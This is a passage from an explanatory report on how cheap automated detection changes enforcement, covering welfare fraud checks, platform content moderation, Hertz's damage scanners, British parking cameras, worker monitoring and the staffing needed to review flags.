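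HMRC changed both practices when it restarted in March 2026. It now checks payroll records first and gives people a month to respond before suspending payments. It has also added ferry and train data and excluded Northern Irish claimants travelling to Ireland. It opened 50 new cases a week at first, then 100. At 100 a week, it would need more than four and a half years to open as many cases as it did in three months in 2025, although it plans to speed up.

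The first rollout still saved an estimated £60 million, about half the £128 million HMRC had expected for the year. Roughly 9,000 of the claimants were ineligible, so abandoning the travel data altogether would also have a cost. HMRC had considered asking every family to reconfirm its eligibility regularly, which would have put a smaller burden on each family but affected millions more people.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a good sign, but the small total is poor evidence that the suspensions did little harm, because people had to show financial loss or distress to get anything.

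### Bank accounts and biased models

The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other British benefits, is also expanding its use of data. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 lets it require banks to look for accounts that receive certain benefits but seem to break the eligibility rules. One likely sign is a balance above £16,000, the usual savings limit for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

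As with travel records, a high balance is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that somebody has broken the rules. Some compensation payments don't count towards the limit, and an account holder may be looking after someone else's money. The department says a member of staff will look into each case before deciding whether the claimant is still eligible.

In 2024 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions analysed a machine-learning model that selects requests for Universal Credit advances for review. It found statistically significant differences in outcomes by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but hadn't tested for differences by race. Officials kept using the model, arguing that a caseworker always makes the final decision.

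Whether a caseworker's review protects claimants depends on what the caseworker knows and whether payments continue during the review. Dutch officials reviewed flagged claims without knowing why the model had flagged them, and British officials stopped paying families before checking payroll records. If the Department for Work and Pensions keeps paying people while it investigates, a mistaken match from a bank will mostly take up their time, but if it stops paying first, they may be unable to cover the rent.

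## Which rules do platforms enforce when software moderates?

YouTube's Content ID system, which looks for copyrighted music and film in uploaded videos, handled about 2.5 billion claims in 2025. In most cases, the copyright owner left the video online and took its advertising revenue. No platform polices insults or lies this thoroughly, although the big ones have rules against harassment and can scan every public post. Software recognises some breaches more easily than others, and some victims are better able to penalise a platform.

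### What software can recognise

The cheapest method is matching. Software reduces a song or picture to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of files already identified. This suits rules about particular works and images, including copyright, known terrorist videos and known pictures of child sexual abuse. Platforms report millions of these abuse pictures to the authorities. Matching can't recognise an insult that nobody has written before. The fixed cost is high, but each extra comparison costs almost nothing. In its *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, Google puts its investment in copyright tools at "hundreds of millions of dollars".

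Platforms use classifiers to find new material. Engineers give a program many posts that people have labelled as, say, nudity or not nudity, and the program learns to score new posts. The platform removes anything above a chosen score. Classifiers work best where most people would agree on the labels, as with nudity, gore and spam. Checking one more post costs very little, but each new rule or language may need thousands of new labels.

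When few posts break a rule, a classifier can remove more posts wrongly than correctly. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rule, and the classifier catches 90% of those posts but also flags 0.5% of innocent ones. Out of a million posts, it removes 900 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. If the platform requires a higher classifier score before removing a post, the classifier might catch only 60% of breaches and flag 0.01% of innocent posts. It would then remove 600 posts correctly and about 100 wrongly.

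A platform can give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, a written rule and a post, perhaps with the surrounding conversation, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. This makes language models better suited to harassment, hate speech and scams, where meaning depends on context. If the rule changes, staff may only need to edit the text. Each decision takes far more computing than a classifier's but costs much less than a moderator's time. Researchers have begun to test how consistently models apply written rules.

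### YouTube's 2.5 billion claims

YouTube's Content ID claims rose 14% in 2025, to 2,502,941,368, according to *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, TorrentFreak's summary of the platform's latest transparency report. Only 4,454 rights holders used the system, averaging about 562,000 claims each. Content ID accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Nearly all Content ID claims are automated, including 99.63% of those made in the second half of 2023.

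Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims in 2025, or 0.51% of all claims. They won 67% of those disputes, or about 8.7 million. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases, the owner had to sue or let the video stay up, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

The low dispute rate doesn't show that the other claims were correct, because someone whose video earns a few cents has little reason to contest a claim. Uploaders have more reason to object when they lose the whole video. They appealed 9.9% of the removals that copyright owners requested through YouTube's web form, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims.

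In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert tested YouTube's Content ID by privately uploading several thousand videos. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged. The first figure covers only videos that should have escaped a claim, which may be a small part of what Content ID normally flags, so it doesn't mean that 45% of YouTube's claims are false. The researchers blame the wrongful flags on "copyright trolls", who claim works they don't own.

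Major record labels got much more effective enforcement on YouTube than independent ones. Researchers attribute such imbalances mainly to YouTube's rules on who can use Content ID, not to the matching technology. YouTube has approved 7,626 rights holders to use the system, whereas 295,531 filed removal requests through the web form in 2025. A singer without access to Content ID may have to look for copies of her songs herself.

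YouTube has a reason to limit who can use Content ID. Its reviewers thought that more than 6% of removal requests sent through the open web form were probably false claims of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. Opening Content ID to everyone could help small musicians, but it could also help people who make false claims.

### When copying becomes a payment

A copyright owner can tell Content ID to block matching videos, track their audience or collect their advertising revenue. In 2025 owners chose to collect the revenue in over 90% of claims. By December 2024 they had received more than $12 billion through the system. Grosse Ruse-Khan describes this in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* as a move from blocking to monetisation.

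According to Google's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a claim affects the video but usually not the uploader's channel. If the video is a YouTube Short between one and three minutes long, YouTube blocks it while a claim is active, whatever the copyright owner prefers.

Content ID acts much like an automatic licence for works in its database. Someone who adds a hit song to a holiday video doesn't ask permission, and the label earns money if people watch. This resembles Polinsky and Shavell's result that the best fine equals the harm when detection is free. The charge is the video's advertising revenue, which may be more or less than the harm to the owner but rises with the size of the audience.

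The same arrangement rewards false claims. A person who registers somebody else's music can collect revenue from every uploader who doesn't object. Even a correct match may not be a breach, because the law sometimes lets a critic or teacher use part of a work without permission.

### Why copyright gets more enforcement than harassment

Software can detect copied recordings more easily than harassment, because a record label can give YouTube the exact recording it wants to protect. Someone facing harassment can't supply every insult in advance, and the same words may be a threat from a stranger but a joke from a friend. Defamation is harder still, because a moderator would often need to know whether a damaging statement is true. If a customer accuses a restaurant of poisoning him, neither a classifier nor a language model can tell from the post whether it did.

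American law widens the difference. It protects platforms from copyright damages only if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing infringing material when its owner complains. Viacom, a media company, sued YouTube for $1 billion in 2007, the year YouTube launched Content ID. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most defamation suits over what their users write, but it doesn't apply to copyright. A platform therefore risks far more by ignoring a film studio's copyright complaint than by ignoring a restaurant owner's complaint about a defamatory review.

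Copyright owners also automate their complaints. Google Search handled over 5 billion copyright removal requests in 2025, up from about 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Software makes requests so easy to send that many are pointless, including many for pages that Google had never listed. A person with an abusive former partner, however, usually has to report each message by hand.

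### What the EU's records show

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they removed or restricted something, and to send each explanation to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a 2025 study of 439 million of these explanations from eight very large platforms, found that the platforms made the vast majority of their decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe.

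Uniform decisions work better for a platform's own rules on nudity or spam than for national laws. ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the Digital Services Act also covers material that is illegal in only one member state. For example, a statement might be defamatory in one country and lawful in another.

The database is a weaker guide to which rules platforms automate most. Each entry gives a category of rule and states whether the platform used automation, but platforms supply the entries themselves, and the 439-million-entry study found significant discrepancies in the data. A few marketplaces also dominate the totals, so an automation rate for all platforms together mostly reflects their moderation. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*,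 an independent summary of the data.

The entries have become easier to check. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains that companies' transparency reports now use the same categories as the database. If a platform reports that a tenth of its removals concerned scams, researchers can see whether its database entries show the same share.

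The database contains only cases in which a platform acted, so better categories won't reveal the enforcement gap. If a platform ignores a complaint about harassment, no entry appears. An entry also doesn't show that the decision was right. Platforms have reversed nearly 50 million decisions since 2024 after users appealed, according to Commission figures in Szczepanski (2026), *DSA : Strengthening Platform Moderation*.

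### Meta tries enforcing less

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe material, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and stopped using them to look for every kind of breach. For less serious breaches, it would usually wait for somebody to report the post. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also promised that filters would need "much higher confidence" before removing anything (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

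Meta's stated reason was that it was removing too many innocent posts. In December 2024 it removed millions of items a day. Excluding its action against large spam attacks, it estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

By the end of March 2025, Meta reported half as many mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. If these figures are counts of mistakes rather than error rates, much of the improvement could come from removing less, because a platform that halves its removals at the same error rate also halves its mistakes.

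Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's worldwide removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Meta had also relaxed its rules on hate speech, so some posts it would once have removed no longer broke any rule.

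The error rate seems to have fallen less than the number of mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals worldwide was wrong, the low end of the range Meta estimated in December 2024. By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

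To measure how much harmful material remains, Meta estimates its prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts that break the rules. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change. Violent and graphic content rose more:

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
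|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | about 0.09% | More people sharing it, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and procedures for the reviewers who label samples |
| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The measured share roughly tripled in eighteen months, but the change in labelling means the later figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The early 2025 increase is better evidence because it came before that change, and Meta attributed part of it to enforcing less. A war or a widely shared killing could explain some of the later increase.

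Even if the average stays stable, some users could suffer serious harm. Most people on Facebook never see the abuse aimed at one teenager, so a campaign that drives her off the site barely changes the average.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including bullying and hate speech. Removals for those breaches fell sharply but continued, so the warning overstated the initial effect. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Lebanon, objected that user reports are less reliable than automated enforcement because people judge posts differently and use the reporting tools inconsistently. If most people who see a hateful post agree with it, perhaps nobody will report it.

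EFF, an American digital rights group, supported Meta's aim of making fewer automated mistakes but condemned it for selectively allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta could have raised its standard of proof without changing what counted as hate speech, but it did both at once, so we can't tell from its figures how much each change contributed.

### Language models replace moderators

Meta then turned to software that might enforce more rules with fewer errors. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems for content enforcement over the next few years. According to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), it planned to rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators but keep people for some of the work.

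AI was doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Meta planned to raise this to more than 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). The 90% refers to reviewing work, so it doesn't necessarily mean that 90% of moderators will lose their jobs.

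TikTok is also cutting human moderators as it moves to what it calls AI-first moderation, and some of those it dismissed are fighting back (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Not every moderator layoff is evidence of replacement by AI. A Meta contractor in Barcelona laid off 2,062 people in 2025 and attributed the layoffs to the end of its contract. A union has asked a court to cancel the redundancies, which it calls retaliation against workers for exercising their rights (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*).

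In Meta's own tests, the new systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more breaches, according to a company statement in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. If human reviewers get 10 in every 100 removals wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would leave 8.7. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but at Meta's scale it would still mean a great many wrongful removals.

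Some tasks improved much more. Meta reported 60% fewer errors in detecting adult sexual solicitation, according to Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper. After Meta used language models to close gaps in enforcement, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Prevalence figures are better evidence than a laboratory test because they concern what users saw, but Meta had also said it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. A model that misreads a post during enforcement could misread similar posts when measuring prevalence.

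Meta employees gave the Guardian a much less favorable account in November 2026. They said the systems often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and others had disappeared. One employee called the situation "really a mess". Meta denied that its moderation was failing.

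The employees' account and Meta's test results could both be accurate, because an average across all posts can improve while decisions in Amharic or Sinhala get worse. Meta's systems reportedly cover 98% of the languages people use online, but a system that can process a language can still make errors on posts that involve slang or local politics. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* argues that the staff cuts will be most dangerous in poorer countries, where Meta already enforced its rules inconsistently and online abuse has sometimes led to violence. Publishing error rates for each language would help settle the disagreement.

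### When a platform bans the wrong person

A wrongful ban is usually more serious than a wrongful removal, because a user can lose years of photographs and messages, and a shop can lose its main way of reaching customers. Human rights groups have seen a rapid increase in people wrongly losing accounts, according to *Це справжній хаос*, ipress.ua's Ukrainian summary of the Guardian's investigation. The employees feared that such errors could silence people at politically critical moments.

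These complaints show that wrongful bans happen but not how common they are. Meta's figure of about 91% correct decisions covers removed content, not disabled accounts. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted against 1 billion accounts it classed as fake. If it were wrong about one in a thousand, it would have blocked a million genuine accounts.

A software bug can also repeat the same mistake across a whole platform before anyone notices, affecting far more posts than the few hundred a careless moderator can misjudge in a day. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a very brief period, according to the company's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

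Users can appeal, but employees told the Guardian that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a complicated case. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, is now examining for the first time how the company disables accounts.

### Laws and advertisers

Governments can make platforms enforce rules that the platforms wouldn't otherwise enforce. Indonesia required automatic blocking at scale, and in the second half of 2024 Meta restricted over 84 million items there under laws against gambling content. That was more than 99% of everything Meta restricted worldwide under local law in that period. Such restrictions fell to 35 million worldwide in the following six months, mainly because Meta blocked less automatically in Indonesia.

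A law that punishes a platform only for what it leaves up encourages it to remove too much, because a doubtful post could bring a fine and the platform has little to lose by removing it. The EU's right of appeal gives users some protection, but they can use it only after the platform has removed the post.

Advertisers matter because they provide nearly all the money. Advertising brought in $59.36 billion of Meta's $60.80 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains* (2026). Few companies want their products beside pornography or a beheading, so platforms have a commercial reason to look for both. X, formerly Twitter, took the risk of losing advertisers seriously enough to sue the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023, saying the group's work on hate speech had driven advertisers away and cost it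 tens of millions of dollars. A court dismissed the case the following year.

Advertisers can also break the rules, and a platform that enforces the rules against them loses revenue. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained. That figure doesn't include the scam advertisements that Meta missed and was paid to run.

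## How do companies use cheap detection on customers and workers?

A car rental contract usually makes the customer responsible for new damage, but in the past most dents and scrapes never led to a bill, according to *Hertz Turns AI Loose On Renters*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing. At busy airports, the priority was to clean the car and get it to the next customer. Many contracts have similar terms that companies rarely enforced because checking cost more than it earned.

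### What is a scratch worth?

A government may enforce a rule at a loss because it wants people to obey it. A company will normally pursue a breach only if doing so pays:

q × B > c + g

Here B is the bill, q is the chance the customer pays it, c is the cost of detection and billing, and g is the profit lost when annoyed customers go elsewhere.

Suppose a company can charge a customer $150 for a scratch, and that for now every customer pays and nobody leaves. If inspection and billing cost $200, the company would lose $50 by charging for the scratch, so it doesn't. If they cost $2, it gains $148 under the same contract, so it sends the bill.

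Now suppose one in ten billed customers never comes back, and each departure costs the company $1,000 in future profit. That averages $100 a bill, which shrinks the gain on each scratch to $48. If one in five leaves, the company loses $52 on each scratch and should go back to ignoring them. Once detection is cheap, customers' ability to leave can matter more than the cost of inspection in deciding whether a company enforces a rule.

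### Hertz scans its cars

Hertz announced in April 2025 that it would inspect cars at American airports with scanners made by UVeye, a software company. Hertz had lost $2.9 billion the year before (Morris, 2025, *Hertz is rolling out AI-powered inspections*). The scanners take thousands of pictures of a car before and after each rental, and software checks them for new damage.

One of the first disputed bills appeared in The Drive's *This Is What Happens When Hertz's AI Scanner Finds Damage*, and was for a scuffed wheel. Jalopnik's *$440 Charge For A Wheel Scuff Raises Questions* gives the breakdown of that bill. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2025) described a second case in a letter to Hertz, and CBS News' *Behind the controversial AI tech used to inspect rental vehicles for damages* reported a third:

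| Damage | Repair | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffed wheel | $250 | $190 | $440 |
| Two small dents | $160 | $190 | $350 |
| One dent | $80 | $115 | $195 |

CBS News reports an $80 repair charge for the two dents, but the total adds up only if each dent cost $80.

Hertz defines one of its fees as "the cost to detect and estimate the damage". Because the customer pays for the inspection, the company has much less reason than before to ignore small scratches. The fee may help to recover the price of the scanners, but finding one more dent seems unlikely to cost anything like $100. Hertz declined to tell The Drive whether the scanners had raised its fees.

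By late August 2025 Hertz had scanned over 675,000 rentals, and it said more than 97% showed no billable damage, which leaves up to about 20,000 that did. View from the Wing estimates that big airport locations used to bill between 0.3% and 1% of renters, and concludes that Hertz now bills about five times as many. The comparison is rough, because 3% is an upper limit and Hertz may not have billed for every case of billable damage. But it's plausible, and UVeye advertises that its scanners find "5X more damage than manual checks".

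Most of the damage that Hertz renters disputed seems to have been real. The Drive's *How to Stop Hertz's AI Rental Car Damage Scanners From Screwing You* found that Hertz often charged for marks so small that a human inspector might have ignored them, though a few may not have been damage at all. As of spring 2026, no public breakdown of false positives existed, according to Carscoops' *Hertz Says Its AI Catches Damages, JFK's Grandson Says It's Catching Renters*.

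Hertz said its damage policy hadn't changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Hertz AI Sparks Rental Rage*. Even if that's true, customers could be much worse off, because a policy of charging for every scuff is lenient in practice if nobody looks for scuffs. Hertz could have kept the old leniency by setting the scanners to ignore more minor damage. UVeye told CBS News that it calibrates its scanners to detect different levels of damage for different clients.

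### Why renters pay instead of arguing

The customer with the $195 bill could settle for $130 by paying within a day. Suppose that she loses the discount if she disputes the charge, and that she has a chance w of getting it cancelled. Even if arguing takes no time at all, it's worthwhile only when

195 × (1 − w) < 130

so she needs a better than one-in-three chance of winning. If the dispute takes up $30 worth of her time, she needs a chance of nearly one in two. A discount like this can persuade people to pay bills they have decent grounds to contest.

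Hertz also made disputes slow. The customer with the scuffed wheel couldn't reach a person through the damage chatbot, which could only flag his case for later review. Hertz promised to answer his email within ten business days, but his last discount expired after seven days. Another customer complained that branch staff blamed the scanner and said they had no control over the charge, according to Information Age's *Hertz faces backlash over AI car scanners*.

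In a letter to Hertz, the House Oversight Committee (2025) wrote that Hertz was apparently the only American rental company to send customers damage assessments without human review. An employee could review a bill after a complaint, but that isn't much of a safeguard if most people pay first. In the $195 case, an employee in Atlanta had seen no damage on the car, but Hertz's reviewer upheld the charge.

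### Has the bad publicity worked?

Adam Foley, the customer with the two dents, wrote about them on LinkedIn. The story reached the national news, and Hertz waived the charge. Foley doubted that it would have done so without the publicity.

There is less sign of a wider change. Hertz told CBS News that it was still refining the process, but in spring 2026 it was still defending the scanners with the same 97% figure. In November 2026 Hertz reported its strongest quarterly revenue in three years. Any boycott was therefore too small to stop the company growing, though the scanners may still have hurt its reputation, since company-wide revenue depends on many other things.

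Renters have alternatives. In August 2025 Enterprise said it didn't use UVeye's scanners at its rental locations, and Avis described its damage assessments as "human-led". Sixt scans cars but has people check the photographs, according to The Korea Daily's *Hertz Customers Charged AI-Detected Damage Fees at U.S. Airports*. Foley said he would probably have rented elsewhere if he had known about the scanner. But competition can't do much if customers first learn of the scanner from the bill. When a CBS News crew rented a car from Hertz in Phoenix, nobody mentioned the scanner until the crew asked, and the crew couldn't see the "before" pictures.

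The rental industry is worried about regulation. Auto Rental News' *Why Is JFK's Grandson Interested In Your Rental Fleets?* (2026) urged companies to agree on their own standards before politicians imposed some, and asked whether customers should pay only for serious damage while companies cover the cost of short, minor scratches. That would come close to restoring the old tolerance for minor damage. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, won't disclose whether it is investigating Hertz.

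### Private parking in Britain

British parking companies have automated enforcement on a much larger scale. They issued around 14.4 million tickets in 2024/25, more than double the number six years earlier, according to *Parking charges*, a July 2026 announcement by the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law. The latest annual figure is just under 17 million, or about 46,000 a day, according to the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *PM puts the brakes on rip-off parking charges and car scams* (2026).

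In many of these car parks, a camera reads number plates as cars enter and leave. Software works out how long each car stayed and compares this with the free period or the payment record. If the driver seems to have broken the terms, the company buys the registered keeper's name and address from the government's Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) and posts a charge. Since 2012 the law in England and Wales has let companies pursue the keeper if they can't find out who was driving. Enforcement by public speed cameras also works through the registered keeper.

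The camera measures time on the site, which isn't always time spent parked. In July 2026 the CMA began investigating whether Euro Car Parks, one of the largest operators, treats drivers fairly when it charges them for time spent queuing for petrol, filling up or using a car wash. It is also examining how the company handles appeals. The CMA has reached no conclusions, and the first stage runs until spring 2027, according to the CMA's *Euro Car Parks* (2026).

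A parking company has far less goodwill to lose than Hertz because its customer is the landowner, not the driver. An angry shopper might go to a different supermarket, but the parking company suffers only if the landowner notices and cares enough to replace it. A patient with a hospital appointment may have nowhere else to park. In the formula, g is therefore close to zero, and little except the law stops the company from pursuing every overstay that is likely to be profitable.

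The difference is one of degree. Hertz also has little future business to lose from a tourist who rents a car once a decade, and a supermarket chain that loses regular customers has good reason to demand longer grace periods.

### How much do courts and regulators help?

English courts won't enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the company's legitimate interest in having customers keep the contract. ParkingEye, which used number-plate cameras to run a retail car park in Chelmsford, charged Barry Beavis £85 for overstaying the two-hour limit by 56 minutes. Beavis challenged the charge under this rule. The overstay had cost ParkingEye nothing, but in 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld the charge, finding that ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in freeing up spaces for other shoppers and that £85 wasn't excessive for that purpose.

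American courts generally ask whether a fixed charge was a reasonable estimate of the loss. A renter could argue that $115 in fees on an $80 repair fails such a test, and Hertz could answer that the fees cover real costs. But few people will go to court over $115, so courts may never apply the test in the cases where automation produces the most bills.

A regulator can act for thousands of customers at once. The CMA can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. It has fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for failing to respond to a legal demand for information, according to *CMA fines Euro Car Parks £473k* (Moran, 2026). The company has appealed.

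In October 2026, Britain's government also put a proposed code of practice for private parking before Parliament. It would give drivers five minutes to decide whether to park and ten minutes to leave. Companies would have to cancel a charge on appeal if the driver could show that a breakdown, a medical emergency or a broken ticket machine caused the violation. Someone who typed the wrong registration number would pay at most £20. The industry's code already contains some of these protections, including the £20 limit.

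Under the new code, the main threat to parking companies is losing access to DVLA data. Without the keeper's address, a company can still photograph cars but will struggle to collect any money. The threat depends on the government checking what companies do. RAC's *Government audit identifies issues with more than half of private parking firms* reports that an official audit found issues with more than half of private parking firms' use of DVLA data.

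Progress on a private parking code has been slow, partly because parking companies can afford to challenge it in court. In 2019, Parliament passed the law calling for a code. The government withdrew its first decisions on charges and debt recovery fees after operators went to court, according to the British Parking Association's *Update on The Private Parking Code of Practice Act*. The new version of the code keeps the maximum charge at £100 and still isn't in force. Ministers plan to consult in 2027 on whether to cut or abolish the extra debt recovery fee of up to £70.

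Hertz's customers would benefit immediately from one feature of British parking. The CMA tells drivers that they remain eligible for the early payment discount if they appeal to the operator within 14 days. They therefore lose only time by appealing, so even someone with a modest chance of winning has a reason to try.

### Insurers look at the roof

Home insurers can use cheap detection to drop customers rather than bill them. Sending an inspector to every house each year would be expensive, but one aerial survey can photograph a whole town. Software then checks the photos for worn roofs, overhanging trees and yard clutter. If the insurer expects to pay more in claims on a house than it collects in premiums, it can refuse to renew the policy.

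The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2024 that an insurer dropped a homeowner in northern California because of aerial photographs of her roof and wouldn't let her see them. She paid for an independent inspection that found the roof had another ten years of life, but the insurer didn't reconsider.

An insurer is entitled to care about a bad roof, and a warning with time for repairs could help the owner too. The danger is that the insurer will act on a photograph alone. Switching companies may not help much if the next insurer buys the same photographs, so competition protects a homeowner less than it protects a car renter. State regulators could require insurers to show customers the evidence and give them time to fix the problem.

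### When the software flags a worker

Losing a job or a platform account is far more serious than a $440 bill, and a company with plenty of applicants may lose little by replacing a worker. In documents The Verge published in 2019, Amazon acknowledged dismissing about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year. Its software tracked workers' productivity and could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said supervisors could override it.

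European authorities have put some limits on how companies use automated detection. France's data protection regulator fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million in December 2023. Workers' hand scanners had logged interruptions of less than ten minutes and flagged items that a worker scanned within 1.25 seconds of the previous one. The regulator objected that workers might have to justify even very short breaks. Amazon disputed the findings.

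In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decision to close several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. European law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, and Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

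A 2024 EU directive goes further and requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Employers could still satisfy a weak version of the rule by having someone approve hundreds of closures a day, so the Dutch court's questions about what the reviewers knew and whom they asked will still matter.

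### When customers and workers do the checking

Companies break contracts and consumer laws too, and their customers must decide whether enforcing their rights is worth the effort. A 2004 EU regulation set compensation of €250 to €600 for many flight disruptions, but a passenger owed €250 may give up if the airline ignores the first letter. Claims companies such as AirHelp check flight records automatically and pursue the airline in return for a share of the money. Evidence that a plane landed four hours late can be used for every passenger on board, so each additional claim takes little extra work. If the company keeps 35%, the passenger gets €162.50, while passengers who give up usually get nothing.

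The airline can still refuse a claim if the delay came from extraordinary circumstances, such as dangerous weather, and it holds many of the records that would show the cause. Automatic payment would be better for passengers than automated claims. In 2024 the US Department of Transportation told airlines to refund cancelled flights without waiting for passengers to ask, at least when the passengers had declined another flight.

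Customers' tools can also be unreliable. DoNotPay, an American company that began with a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $193,000.

The main difficulty in recovering unpaid wages is often proof, because the employer keeps the timesheets. Australia's Fair Work Ombudsman offers a phone app that uses location data to record when workers arrive and leave. A waiter whose payslip shows 38 hours can use that record as evidence that he worked 46, but he still has to decide whether to accuse the manager who sets his shifts.

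## What becomes scarce once detection is cheap?

Once a machine can find breaches cheaply, people still have to check which of its flags are right, investigate the serious ones and hear the appeals. For years before Robodebt, the computers at Australia's welfare agency found far more discrepancies than its staff could investigate.

### How many people does a detection system need?

Suppose an agency checks a million cases a year, and 1% of them are breaches. Its software catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 2% of the other cases:

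True flags: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

False flags: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

About two-thirds of the 29,300 flags are wrong, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise that the software classifies 98% of all cases correctly.

A reviewer who checks ten flags a day for 220 days gets through 2,200 a year, so the agency needs about 13 reviewers to screen a million cases, which is a modest cost. At ten million cases, it needs about 133 reviewers, while its computing bill may hardly change. A quick check also isn't always enough. If proving each of the 9,500 real breaches in the original million cases takes an investigator two days, the agency also needs 86 investigators.

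Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would find 400 more breaches and give reviewers 400 more flags to check. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 1% would remove 9,900 flags and free four or five reviewers. An agency short of staff will often gain more from fewer false flags than from better detection.

### The firm that keeps changing its conduct

This arithmetic assumes that people behave the same way however closely the agency watches them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that reacts. A regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes it, the firm can stop, or it can pay to redesign its conduct into a modified violation that the regulator has to detect again. Sanctions are capped, so the regulator can't keep raising the fine until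 the firm stops.

The model has three equilibria, or stable patterns of behaviour. In full compliance, the firm never breaks the rule. In "harm until recognition", it breaks the rule until the regulator catches it, then stops. In persistent redesign, it pays each fine and launches a new version.

A regulator can spend more and achieve nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden fee earns a firm $100,000 a month, the maximum fine is $50,000 and a redesign costs $150,000. The fine and redesign together cost $200,000, so a new version is worthwhile if the regulator takes more than two months to recognise it.

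| Time to recognise each version | What the firm does | Cases in the first year | Harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Keeps redesigning | 2 | 12 months |
| 3 months | Keeps redesigning | 4 | 12 months |
| 6 weeks | Stops after one fine | 1 | 6 weeks |
| 1 week | Never starts | 0 | None |

Cutting recognition time from six months to three doubles the regulator's caseload, but customers still pay the hidden fee all year. Only a larger investment that cuts the time to under two months reduces the harm. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that partial investments in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence.

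The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign to $20,000, a new version has to earn only $70,000, and the regulator must recognise it within about three weeks to make the firm stop. Six weeks would no longer be fast enough. When people have to review everything the software flags, false positives make this deadline harder to meet, because reviewers spend time on innocent firms while the guilty one carries on.

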